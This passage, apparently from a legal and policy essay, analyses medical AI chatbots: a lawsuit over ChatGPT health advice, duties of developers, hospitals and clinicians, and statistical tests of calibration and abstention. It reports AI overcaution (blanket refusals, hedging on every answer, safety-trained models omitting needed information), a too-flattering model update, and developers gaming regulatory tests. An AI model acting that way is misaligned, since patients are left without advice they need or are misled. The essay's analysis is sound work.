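Every user faces the same 5% risk with the label and has no reason to treat one answer differently from another. The selective warning lets 100 people know that their own answer is unreliable, and most of the other 900 can rely on theirs. But ten of those 900 receive a dangerous answer with no warning, so the label is still needed.

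Winters's experience, as he describes it, shows the same difference. In 2024 he had seen general advice to consult a doctor, and he kept using ChatGPT. His lawyers argue that better warnings would have made him more sceptical, but a jury might doubt that another general warning would have. A more useful reply to his question about his groin would have been that tenderness there, after weeks of sitting still, can be a sign of a clot, that a chatbot can't rule one out, and that he needed a scan that day. This reply expresses doubt about one specific answer, and it also includes the reason for the doubt and what to do about it, which the GMC's guidance would lead a patient to expect from a doctor.

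Most of the court orders Winters seeks would not produce such a reply. He wants OpenAI to end conversations automatically when someone needs immediate medical help, refuse questions about diagnosis and treatment, and display comprehensive warnings. He also wants it to pause its health products until outside auditors find them safe. Refusing all such questions would have blocked the reply he received in October 2024, which he says told him when to seek care. Ending a conversation is safe only if the last message tells the user to call an ambulance.

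### Too much hedging

Training a chatbot to add doubts to every answer would not avoid the problem. Doubts attached to all 1,000 answers would work like a longer label, and Anna would learn to skip them, as people skip the general caveats in a leaflet. If she took them seriously, she would go to hospital with every ache, or give up on the chatbot and perhaps get no advice at all.

An overly cautious chatbot can also harm patients by leaving out information they need. *IatroBench* (2026) tested six models and scored their answers separately for harmful content and harmful omissions, with higher numbers meaning more harm. GPT-5.2 scored 0.09 for content and 1.13 for omissions, while Anthropic's Opus scored 0.16 and 0.79. The researchers had ranked both among the models most heavily trained for safety.

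Caution does not explain all the omissions, however, because Llama 4 Maverick had the worst score for omissions, at 2.28, and also one of the two worst for harmful statements. Opus also did the scoring, which is a reason to treat its own good result with some care.

HealthBench, a test OpenAI released in May 2025, is meant to reward the right amount of doubt. It contains 5,000 health conversations, with scoring criteria written by 262 doctors. One of its seven themes is responding under uncertainty. The doctors sorted the conversations in this theme into those where more information could reduce the doubt, those where doubt would remain whatever the user added, and those with no real doubt. Each type calls for a different answer. If Anna has not mentioned whether she is breathless, the chatbot should ask. If only a blood test can settle the question, it should say so and send her to get one.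 If she asks whether a normal dose of paracetamol is safe for a healthy adult, it should simply answer.

Scores on HealthBench have risen quickly. GPT-4o scored 32%, OpenAI's o3 scored 60% in 2025, and GPT-5 scored about 67% that August. Tech Justice Law seems to be referring to GPT-5's result when it complains that a newer model "didn't clear a 70% success rate". That misreads the score, which is the share of available points earned, not the share of conversations handled safely. The total is also weak evidence in OpenAI's favor. A model could gain points for clear writing and complete explanations while remaining just as bad at admitting doubt, so the score for the uncertainty theme is the one that matters here.

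### The companies' case

Pusateri also told Reuters that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never replace medical care, but that AI chat can improve healthcare. The argument about access is strong, because many people can't see a doctor quickly, and Winters turned to ChatGPT partly because he felt that doctors had not listened. Wu and colleagues found that every model did better than doing nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of their cases.

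But being better than nothing is a weak standard when someone can get care. Winters's church members wanted him to go to hospital, so the alternative to the chatbot's advice was a doctor. Anna could call a nurse or an ambulance, so an answer that is better than none may still be worse for her than the care it persuades her to skip. The access argument therefore supports letting chatbots answer medical questions, but it doesn't justify answers that discourage people from getting help.

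Companies can also point out that models improve much faster than courts work. By the time Winters sued over GPT-4o, OpenAI had reversed an April 2025 update that made the model too flattering, and had withdrawn the model altogether. The GPT-6 series has since replaced GPT-5.4, the best model available for the doctors' trial, so the error rates above come from older systems and may overstate how often today's models fail. Omissions may still be a problem, because users have less reason to check for incomplete answers when a model is right more often.

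The third defence rests on the terms of use. OpenAI's policies bar people from using ChatGPT for medical advice unless a licensed professional is involved, according to Law360's reporting in the ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. Winters's lawyers say this rule dates from 29 October 2025, three months after his embolism, and that the earlier policy restricted giving medical advice to others.

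This is the weakest of the three defences. OpenAI publishes figures on how many millions of people ask ChatGPT about their health, and a few months after adopting the rule it launched a product and invited them to upload their medical records to it. Google sent similarly mixed messages about its skin app. A term that a company expects users to ignore may help the company in a contract dispute, but it gives Anna no information about whether her heart could be causing her chest pain.

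## Which duties should fall on developers, deployers and clinicians

Scott Winters is suing over advice that no doctor checked, while the doctors in *Jandre* and *Taylor* used no diagnostic software. Many patients, though, hear whatever a doctor passes on after reading a program's result. The rulings, guidance and regulations on uncertain diagnoses suggest seven duties that someone might owe Anna in that situation.

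| Duty | Support | Against, or limiting it | Who could perform it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a dangerous alternative not yet excluded | *Jandre*, *Hii Chii Kok*, a broad reading of the GMC's guidance | *Taylor*, *Davies*, Wisconsin's Act 111 | Clinician, or the developer of an app used at home |
| Admit a weak method | *Jandre*, *Hii Chii Kok*, the breast density notice | *Davies* and Act 111, by implication | Developer supplies the miss rate; clinician or deployer tells the patient |
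| Say what would settle the question | *Gates*, *Martin*, *Jandre*, the GMC's guidance | *Keogan*, *Taylor*, *Davies* | Clinician, or the developer of an app used at home |
| Give return instructions with their reason | Liddell and colleagues; the discharge checklist, for the instructions only | No ruling against it | Clinician, deployer or app |
| Pass on doubtful cases | *Penney*, the labelling of IDx-DR | The Irish Supreme Court's return to ordinary negligence principles | Developer builds in the refusal; deployer provides someone to refer to |
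| Record the doubt | Liddell and colleagues | No ruling against it, but *Flyte* and Act 111 give doctors a reason not to | Clinician in the notes; deployer in the software's log |
| State limits that apply to this patient | The density notice, the FDA's guidance on decision support | *Hii Chii Kok* did not require figures on the scan's track record | Developer, through the program's output; clinician |

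Courts disagree mainly about whether a doctor must name a possible disease, admit that the diagnostic method used was weak, or mention a better test. Any of these disclosures could lead a patient to ask for something the doctor did not recommend. Judges who rejected these duties feared that doctors would have to disclose an endless list of possibilities, such as Justice Hicks's 200 causes of chest pain.

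A narrower duty would avoid the list by covering only a disease that is grave, that the doctor or the program has actually considered, and that someone can test for or treat in time. Anna's doctor could tell her that she has probably strained a muscle, that pressing on her ribs can't rule out a heart problem, and that a blood test in hospital could help. The doctor could add that she should call an ambulance if she becomes breathless or sweaty, because these might be signs of a heart attack. This takes about twenty seconds and fulfils the first four duties in the table. Saying this may also lead the doctor to recommend the test, as Justice Prosser suspected.

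The other duties have met less resistance, partly because courts have seldom considered them. The duty to refer doubtful cases came from the screeners' own profession, so it applies to software only if a developer, hospital or regulator adopts a similar rule. The duty to state limits specific to the patient has the least support in case law. It comes mostly from regulators, and the FDA recommends it only for software that isn't regulated as a device.

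### How far a program resembles a doctor

The most important difference between developers and Dr Bullis is that developers can measure how often their software is wrong, whereas she had no figure for how weak her test was. This is a reason to give developers a stricter duty to disclose that a method is weak. An error rate measured before the injury also reduces hindsight bias, because jurors don't have to guess how large the risk seemed at the time.

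Developers also have more time than doctors. An emergency room doctor has to decide what to tell each patient while others wait, and doctors' groups in Washington cited this pressure when they opposed a wider duty. A developer can spend months on a threshold and a few lines of text, test them on patients, and ask a regulator about them before release. The Wisconsin doctors who complained that they could not predict what a jury would expect had no chance to do this.

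The professional standard is also a poor fit for developers, and the patient standard makes more sense, because software companies have no equivalent of a medical profession with its own training and discipline. If courts judged chatbot companies by common practice in their industry, a label reading "can make mistakes" might be enough.

Scale is harder to assess. If a chatbot that 40 million people a day ask about healthcare needlessly sent 1% of them to hospital, it would cause 400,000 extra visits a day. Giving warnings to more people doesn't make each warning less justified, since the number of emergencies caught grows along with the number of false alarms. But hospitals have limited beds, and the differences between cautious and relaxed doctors partly cancel out, whereas a single program has the same tendency everywhere. These are reasons to set a higher threshold for a program to name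 a dangerous disease, and to take more care in setting it.

A looser duty is also fair where the program lacks something a doctor has. Anna's doctor can notice that she looks puzzled or ask what she fears most, and a patient's particular fears can widen what a doctor has to disclose, as in *Rogers v Whitaker*. A program that sends a score to a doctor's screen can't be expected to account for Anna's fears, so that part of the duty should stay with her doctor. It is harder to excuse a chatbot from this duty if it remembers months of her conversations. A doctor who failed to examine Anna might be careless, but an app that can't examine her is not at fault for that if it tells her so.

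Doctors can also lose their licence. The GMC can't strike off a program, and the American Medical Association opposes licensing one (*Who can be licensed as a physician?*). Much decision-support software also falls outside device regulation, so lawsuits are the main threat to its developer. A patient who sues has to prove causation, and many of the earlier claims failed at that step. The absence of a licence is therefore a reason to put developers' duties into regulations instead of waiting for courts to create them.

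If no clinician is present, nobody can fill a gap in what the software tells the patient. An app that Anna uses at home has to tell her about the possible heart attack, explain that it can't examine her, and send her to someone who can.

### Telling patients that AI was used

Much of the ethical debate is about the simpler question of whether patients should know that their doctor used AI at all. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) sets out the position of Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, and her colleagues. They begin with the patient standard and cite evidence that many patients would think differently about care guided by AI. In recent surveys, 60% of American adults said they would be uncomfortable with their doctor relying on AI, and 63% said it was very true that they would want to be told about its use.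 But doctors do not usually mention software that reads heart traces or simple risk calculators, although these also affect treatment. Mello and her colleagues offer hospitals and clinicians a framework for deciding what to tell patients about AI tools.

The surveys show that many patients care about AI, but patients who are uncomfortable with it would not necessarily refuse treatment that involves it. A patient with suspected sepsis may dislike the idea of the program and still want the antibiotics. The framework also covers only tools with human oversight, because autonomous AI is rare in healthcare, so it leaves out IDx-DR and home chatbots, whose users have no doctor to check the result.

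The philosopher Joshua Hatherley thinks clinicians have no general duty to disclose that they used decision-support software, and he rejects four arguments for such a duty in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2024). One argument is that the software is risky, to which he replies that some of the risks are exaggerated. For example, people who tamper with medical images to fool an algorithm are more likely to want insurance money than to harm patients, and simple detectors catch most attempts. If a tool has serious flaws, he argues, the hospital should restrict it or stop using it rather than ask patients to accept the danger. He also sees a double standard in warning patients about an algorithm's biases when doctors do not warn them about their own.

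Another argument rests on a right to refuse AI. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm derive this right from a right to act on rational concerns about the future, such as AI taking control of key institutions. Hatherley objects that this reasoning would let patients refuse any medical practice they had rational concerns about, including the cost controls of American managed care. He also rejects the arguments that the use of AI is material to patients' decisions and that hiding it undermines their autonomy.

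His main worry is that disclosure could protect hospitals and developers more than patients. Suppose a skin app works badly on dark skin and the clinic mentions this on a form. If the app then misses a melanoma, the clinic can cite the form in its defense. This is a good objection to general notices like the ones Texas requires, and the worry is realistic, since Virginia gives immunity to laboratories that attach a Lyme notice.

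The objection is weaker against the seven duties. Fixing a tool reduces its errors but does not eliminate them, and even a well-made tool that puts Anna's risk of a heart attack at 2% leaves her with a decision to make. The duties do not create a double standard either, because her doctor would owe her the same information after reaching the same estimate without a computer. Lawmakers could address Hatherley's main worry by specifying that disclosing a flaw does not excuse using a tool that should have been withdrawn.

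In an interview for Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, says current informed-consent law does not necessarily require doctors to disclose AI use in most cases. Exceptions include cases where the patient asks or the AI's role is material to a treatment decision. She suggests "proportionate transparency", under which a doctor has a greater duty to explain the AI the more it influences treatment.

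Gerke's rule would require more explanation of an AI the more it influences a doctor's decision. This is reasonable, because the more a doctor relies on a program, the less likely the doctor is to catch its mistakes. But the AI's influence does not measure how uncertain the diagnosis is. A doctor who is already unsure may give only a little weight to an unreliable tool. That patient needs to hear more about uncertainty than one whose doctor relies almost entirely on a very reliable tool, yet the rule would require less explanation.

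A brief notice of AI use has some value because of the exception for patients who ask, since Anna can't ask about a program she has never heard of.

### The argument over who pays

At present the doctor or hospital is usually liable. Brian Anderson, the head of the Coalition for Health AI, says this is true in most American states (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). Developers can sometimes avoid liability by contract. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The court did not hold the developer liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

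In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework that gives doctors, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The framework also targets indemnification clauses, the contract terms that set who reimburses whom after a lawsuit (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). In November the AMA called for laws to protect doctors from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. Under the same policy, developers would have to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data, and a hospital that required doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors.

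According to Tanner, the AMA holds that accountability should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm. This is sensible, and one of the AMA's own examples shows how it might work. Bettelheim reports that the AMA worries an AI system could make a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, which the doctor may have no way to check. Anna's missing lactate is an example. If the program hid the gap, the doctor could not have known about it, and the developer should answer for the harm. But if the screen showed "lactate not measured" and the doctor ignored it, the doctor was best placed to prevent the harm.

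A law that protected any doctor who used a tool "as intended" would blur that distinction unless it defined intended use to include reading the warnings and passing them on. It could also leave patients worse off if legislatures adopted this protection without the AMA's other proposals. Anna would then have no claim against her doctor, and the developer might escape liability, as the one in Alabama did.

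Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring a system's performance, because hospitals may not understand its inner workings well enough to find the flaws. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. Anderson describes a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will control AI agents (programs that act with some independence) and who will be responsible for them. Hospitals fear that an agent could expose patients' records or act for reasons no clinician understands.

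Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has obtained malpractice insurance, and Anderson told Newsweek that Utah was considering shared liability. He thinks more technology companies may accept some responsibility, as Digital Diagnostics has done for its eye scans. Insurance makes it more likely that a patient who wins a claim will be paid, and it gives the insurer a reason to ask for error rates before setting a premium. But it does not require Doctronic to tell patients those rates, and patients would still have to prove their claims.

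### What jurors do with an error rate

Error rates can change how people judge a doctor. In a randomised experiment by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues, more than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in the brain or lung cancer, then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. Accounts of the same case differed only in their information about AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describe the design. The figures below are the shares who sided with the patient.

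| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its "clear" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI had found the abnormality, participants judged the radiologist more harshly. In the brain case, telling them that half of the AI's alarms were false cancelled that effect. Telling them the error rates made less difference in the cancer case. With roughly 135 people in each group, gaps of six or seven percentage points could be due to chance.

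The researchers suggest that reminding people that AI is imperfect makes them more forgiving of human mistakes. A simpler explanation is that participants used the figures sensibly. If half of all alarms are false, a radiologist has a better reason to disagree with one. If a tool that is almost always right when it calls a scan clear also missed the bleed, the bleed was probably hard to see. Repeating the experiment with a less reliable tool could help distinguish these explanations. If 20% of its "clear" results were wrong, its agreement with the radiologist would be weaker evidence that the bleed was hard to see, so sensible jurors should be less lenient than when only 1% were wrong. If the reminder explains the effect, jurors should be at least as lenient as before.

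Either way, the radiologist benefits if the jury hears the error rate, and the patient would have benefited from hearing it earlier. In the hypothetical chest-pain tool, 82% of alarms are false and 2% of patients below the threshold are having a heart attack. A lawyer could use the 82% figure to defend a doctor who ignored an alarm about Anna. If there was no alarm, her doctor could have used the 2% figure to explain why she should come back if she felt worse. The experiment did not test whether jurors are more lenient towards a doctor who gave the patient such a warning, so we don't know from it whether candour protects doctors.

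The hospital's procedures also affect whether people blame the radiologist. In a follow-up by the same group, 282 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. The patient's injury was the same in both versions. Hospitals largely decide whether radiologists have time for two readings, so radiologists can face more blame because of a schedule they did not choose.

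Both experiments used short written cases, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts and deliberate. The pressure to agree with AI also extends beyond American jurors. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 2,808 people in the United States and Germany, including 248 German doctors, to judge a doctor whose patient was harmed by a chemotherapy dose. When the AI recommended the standard dose, all the groups thought it more reasonable to accept the advice than to reject it. American participants rated accepting it 5.45 out of 7 on average and rejecting it 4.74. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, accepting and rejecting it received similar ratings.

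Baird warns that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of extra tests. This is a new form of the defensive medicine Prosser feared. The opposite problem is just as possible. If the program's advice matches usual practice and favours sending Anna home, a doctor who privately doubts it has a legal reason to say nothing and follow it.

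### Doctors who expect the blame

Interviews suggest that doctors feel this pressure without knowing exactly what the law requires. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, asked ten doctors to imagine using an AI system that recommends drug doses. The doctors considered their own clinical judgment the best protection for their patients and themselves, but worried that in a busy hospital they or their colleagues would default to the AI's answer. They also did not know how they would have to change their approach to medical records.

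*It's still 100% on me* (Mansi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), from the same university, drew on interviews with 19 American doctors. They would avoid the tool's output if they were unsure of their legal position, even when they wanted to use it to help patients and colleagues. These are small studies of an imaginary product, so they can't show how many doctors would react this way, but they suggest that vague duties can deprive patients of a useful tool as well as an honest conversation.

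Lawyers could remove some of the vagueness. In *Drawing Out Legal Risks* (Mansi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), lawyers wrote memos on invented cases, including one about an AI tool that translates messages to patients. The lawyers expected less diligence from a doctor whose hospital required the tool than from one who chose it. They also thought a doctor who failed to explain the tool's risks could face an informed-consent claim.

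The law may be less harsh on a doctor who disagrees with AI than the mock jurors were. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) argues that under English law, a doctor is not automatically negligent for declining to follow a machine that is more accurate on average. The law requires a reasonable decision from a person who can understand the available information, and good average results can hide systematic harm to a minority of patients. Michael Froomkin and colleagues, by contrast, predicted in 2019 that once machines are demonstrably better at diagnosis, malpractice law will require their use in some fields.

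These views are closer than they seem. Berz accepts that a duty to use or follow AI can arise, but only if the hospital or another institution has endorsed the tool and the doctor has enough information about it. Some of that information has to be available before anyone adopts the tool, and the rest has to accompany each result. A program that gave Anna's doctor only "2%" would not provide enough information, however accurate it was on average.

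Berz also strengthens the duty to record doubt. If a party to a lawsuit has failed to keep or disclose information under its control, an English court may draw an adverse inference, assuming that the missing information would have hurt that party's case. A hospital that deleted the program's 2% estimate could therefore end up worse off than one that kept it. This would offset the incentive that *Flyte* gives Washington doctors to leave doubts out of their notes.

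### Dividing the duties

The developer should owe the duties that depend on the results of testing the program or on its inputs. It should tell the hospital the program's miss rate and which kinds of patients it has barely tested the program on, and make each result show gaps in the inputs, like the missing lactate. It should also build in a refusal for cases the program can't handle. For an app with no clinician, the developer or the company offering the app should owe the patient all seven duties directly, within the narrower limits on which diseases to name.

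The deployer should be responsible for how the program is used. It often chooses the threshold, so it should be able to justify how many heart attacks it is willing to miss, and it should not hide lower scores that would lead a doctor to warn a patient. It should also keep the log, give doctors time to disagree with the program, and make sure that patients who get no result can be assessed another way.

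The clinician should discuss the diagnostic uncertainty with Anna, because only her doctor can combine the program's estimate with the examination findings and find out what she wants to do. The doctor should not have to describe the training data or be liable for a gap that the screen did not show. But if the program shows a risk that a reasonable patient would want to know about, the doctor should disclose it, even if it falls below the program's threshold.

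If the duties are divided, each party may blame the others. Anna would have to work out whether a missing sentence was the fault of the software, the hospital's settings or her doctor before she could sue anyone. Courts or legislatures could avoid this by making the hospital liable to her for all three and letting it recover the cost from whoever was at fault. *Darnley* partly supports this approach, because the hospital trust was liable for what its receptionist told a patient.

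Hospitals would object that this makes them cover the liabilities of companies they can't inspect. The objection is fair for a small rural hospital, which may have to accept an indemnification clause or go without the software. That is a reason to legally require developers to disclose their error rates, and to ban contracts that shift the cost of withholding them onto hospitals.

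## How a regulator could test whether a tool discloses its uncertainty

A law that makes developers disclose their error rates will protect patients only if somebody checks the rates, which researchers seldom do. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 519 studies of language models in healthcare, of which 1.2% measured calibration. A regulator could test most of the seven duties, some with simple arithmetic and others only with invented cases and human volunteers.

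### Checking a claim of "at most 2%"

Suppose a hospital uses a chest-pain tool to tell 4,000 patients that their risk of a heart attack in the next 30 days is at most 2%. Researchers follow all of them and count 120 heart attacks.

If the true risk were exactly 2%, the highest the claim allows, the expected number of heart attacks would be 4,000 × 0.02 = 80. The standard deviation, which measures how much the count would vary by chance, is the square root of the number of patients times the risk times one minus the risk. Here that is √(4,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 9. The actual count is 40 higher than expected, more than four standard deviations. Chance almost never produces a gap that large, so the claim fails.

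The regulator then repeats the test for the 400 patients who have diabetes, 16 of whom had heart attacks.

| Group | Patients | Expected at 2% | Standard deviation | Observed | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4,000 | 80 | 8.9 | 120 | 3% |
| Patients with diabetes | 400 | 8 | 2.8 | 16 | 4% |

If the true risk for patients with diabetes were 2%, a count of 16 or more would occur less than 1% of the time, so the claim fails for them too. But the 95% confidence interval around their 4% runs from about 2.3% to 6.4%, so the data don't show that they are at higher risk than the other patients. The regulator also has to name its subgroups in advance. If it checked 20 subgroups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would expect one to fail even if the risk were exactly 2% in all of them.

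A small test can also make a risk look lower than it is. Suppose a developer follows 150 low-risk patients and none has a heart attack. If the true risk were 2%, the chance of this would be 0.98 to the power of 150, or 4.8%. That is just under the conventional 5% limit, so the result barely supports a claim that the risk is below 2%. A single heart attack would have left that claim unsupported. When no events occur, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives roughly the highest rate that is still plausible.

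Such a test also often fails good tools. If the true risk is 1%, well within the claim, a group of 150 will include at least one heart attack 78% of the time. To give a tool with that true risk an 80% chance of passing, which statisticians call 80% power, the developer needs about 1,000 low-risk patients and a pass mark of 12 heart attacks or fewer.

A test can fail to disprove a claim without supporting it. With 4,000 patients and a 5% chance of error in each direction, 65 or fewer heart attacks would support a claim of "at most 2%", and 96 or more would contradict it. Any count in between would do neither. A developer should be allowed to display "at most 2%" on a screen only if the count is 65 or fewer.

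### Calibration scores can hide the patients who matter

Many tools give a wide range of percentages, and researchers often summarise their calibration in one number, the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into groups with similar stated confidence. For each group, they find the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A perfectly calibrated tool scores zero.

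Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, put 2,000 medical exam questions to each of six models and asked for a confidence score with every answer. The average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to almost 13 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 ranked second for accuracy but fifth for calibration. Averaged across models, the gap was about 4 points for questions on skin disease and 14 for social and preventive medicine, a difference that would not show in a pooled score. Each specialty had only 100 questions, so some of that difference could be due to chance.

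Accuracy was also a poor guide to calibration in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026). Two Llama models answered 95.7% and 95.0% of questions correctly, but the more accurate one had three times the calibration error. All these models are now old. Newer ones are more accurate, but a regulator can't infer from this whether their stated confidence has improved too.

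Expected calibration error is too lenient a measure for a tool that sends people home. Suppose the hypothetical tool gives 500 of 1,000 patients a 2% risk, but 3% of them have heart attacks. Its 10% and 50% figures are exactly right. Its expected calibration error is half a percentage point, which looks excellent, even though the patients sent home had 50% more heart attacks than the tool predicted. The regulator should therefore check that group separately.

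A regulator should also look at cases where two diagnoses compete. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that was slightly underconfident overall. When signs of Alzheimer's disease and depression conflicted, it was right in four of nine trials, with an average stated confidence of 73%. Nine trials are weak evidence, but a score pooled across all cases would have hidden this overconfidence.

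Another common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a heart attack as 1 and no heart attack as 0. For a stated risk of 2%, the squared difference is 0.0004 if the patient has no heart attack and 0.96 if they have one. The Brier score and calibration error can rank models differently. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark*, a study of blistering diseases of the mouth, Claude had the better Brier score and Gemini the better calibration error. If the regulator doesn't choose the measure beforehand, each developer will report the one that makes its product look better. *TRIAGE*, a reporting framework for clinical models, would help because it asks researchers to list every measure and explain why they chose it.

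### Whether stated doubt follows real error

A regulator could test whether a tool's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones by repeatedly picking one of each at random and counting how often the right answer has the higher confidence. A tool whose confidence is unrelated to whether its answers are right scores 50%, and one that is always more confident in its right answers than its wrong ones scores 100%.

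Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested two small open models on exam questions and found their raw confidence far too high. Dividing each model's internal scores by a single constant removed 82% to 93% of the calibration error. For the weaker model, Jais, this mostly meant lowering the confidence of nearly every answer to around 30%. Jais gave its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones only 58% to 60% of the time, so its confidence was not much more informative than that of the program that printed "10%" for every patient.

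Some older commercial models did no better. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of children's wrist X-rays. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* found that 88% of the most serious errors came with high stated confidence. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) argues that the training steps that make a model more useful also inflate its confidence.

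A regulator can also remove some of the evidence and see whether the stated confidence falls. *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research* tested models on breast tissue. When the researchers masked evidence, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than chance, but the models' average stated confidence was still 68 out of 100. The same method would test whether a tool meets the duty to state limits that apply to the patient. The regulator could delete the lactate result from 200 records and check whether each sepsis alert shows that the result is missing.

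### Comparing tools that may refuse to answer

A regulator can describe a tool that can abstain by its coverage, the share of cases it answers, and its risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of trading coverage against risk back to at least 1970.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) recommends comparing tools at the same coverage, the share of cases they answer. Suppose one tool answers 900 of 1,000 cases and gets 54 wrong, a risk of 6%, while a rival answers 600 and gets 24 wrong, a risk of 4%. If 42 of the first tool's errors were among its 300 least confident answers, withholding those answers would lower its risk to 2% at the rival's coverage. A regulator should ask for the whole curve of risk against coverage, because a developer could otherwise report only the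 point where its tool looks best.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found that withholding low-confidence answers to scientific and biomedical questions often halved the error rate. In Mariya's tests, the better model's error rate on English questions fell from 44% to 10% when it answered only the 20% on which it was most confident, but this left the other 80% unanswered. The regulator should therefore check who is refused as well as how often, since refusals may fall mostly on older patients, as they did with IDx-DR in Germany.

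The test also has to match the product. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) reports that most models' measured uncertainty rose when the question included an explicit option to abstain. A developer could add that option for the regulator's test and leave it out of the product.

### Lists with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a list of possible diagnoses with a promised error rate. The developer takes past cases with known diagnoses, notes the probability the model gave to each correct diagnosis, and sets a cut-off that 90% of those probabilities meet or exceed. For a new patient, the tool lists every diagnosis with a probability at or above the cut-off. If new patients resemble the past ones, the list will contain the right diagnosis at least 90% of the time on average.

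This works even for a bad model, because a bad model produces longer lists. Mariya's lists met their targets to within 0.6 percentage points in all 24 settings. But to include the right answer 90% of the time, Jais had to list 86% of the options in English and 89% in Arabic. For chest pain, a list covering that share of the possible diagnoses would amount to what Justice Hicks called a short course in medicine.

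A worse problem is that a tool can meet an average target while missing every case of a dangerous disease. Suppose 10% of the hypothetical chest-pain tool's patients are having a heart attack. If its lists always left out heart attacks but included the right diagnosis for everyone else, they would be correct 90% of the time, as promised. A regulator should therefore require the tool to meet the target separately for each dangerous disease.

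A tool can also meet its target overall but miss it for some groups of questions. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), one model's lists contained the right answer for only 85% of diagnosis questions, against a target of 90%. Developers can set a separate cut-off for each group, and *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) cites dermatology research that used this method to keep the promised rate across demographic groups. The method requires enough past cases from every group, and Google had too few for the darkest skin. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) adds that the usual guarantee also averages over all the samples of past cases a developer might have drawn. A hospital whose sample happened to be unrepresentative could miss the target for as long as it used that cut-off.

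### Cases built to need a warning

To test whether a tool names dangerous alternatives, doctors could write cases in pairs. In one version, Anna has had chest pain since she moved house and nobody has tested her heart. In the other, she has the same pain, but repeated blood tests and heart traces have already made a heart attack very unlikely. A good answer to the first version says her heart could be the cause and tells her how to find out, while a good answer to the second doesn't send her back to hospital for the same tests.

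The omission rate is the share of cases needing a warning in which the answer leaves it out. The false-alarm rate is the share of the other cases in which the answer includes the warning. A chatbot that mentioned heart attacks every time would score 0% for omissions but 100% for false alarms, so it could not pass by hedging everything. The regulator could mark the rest of the answer by adapting the discharge checklist, with an extra item for the reason behind the return advice.

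Each dangerous disease needs its own pass mark, because an average can hide a very bad answer. In one *IatroBench* scenario, GPT-5.2 scored 4 for harmful omission, the worst possible score, while four of the other five models scored 1. If a tool gives the warning in all 150 test cases, that is only just enough evidence that it omits the warning at most 2% of the time. The 150 cases have to be different, because ten rewordings each of 15 cases would provide much less evidence.

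Using another AI model to mark the answers would save money, but different models rate severity differently. *No-Harm-Jury* cites research by Nasser in which different models' absolute scores showed almost no agreement (0.04, where 1 is perfect). A narrow question, such as whether the answer mentions a possible heart attack, should produce more agreement than a request to rate harm. Doctors would still need to check a sample.

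### Asking the same question in different words

A patient's risk is the same whether she writes "I have chest pain" or "my chest is absolutely killing me". *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewrote medical cases to change the patient's gender or tone and compared five models with ten doctors. The doctors and models decided whether the patient could stay at home, should see someone in person or needed a test or referral. On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of doctors 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than an individual doctor did. Its agreement with the majority fell by 10 points when the patient used more colourful language.

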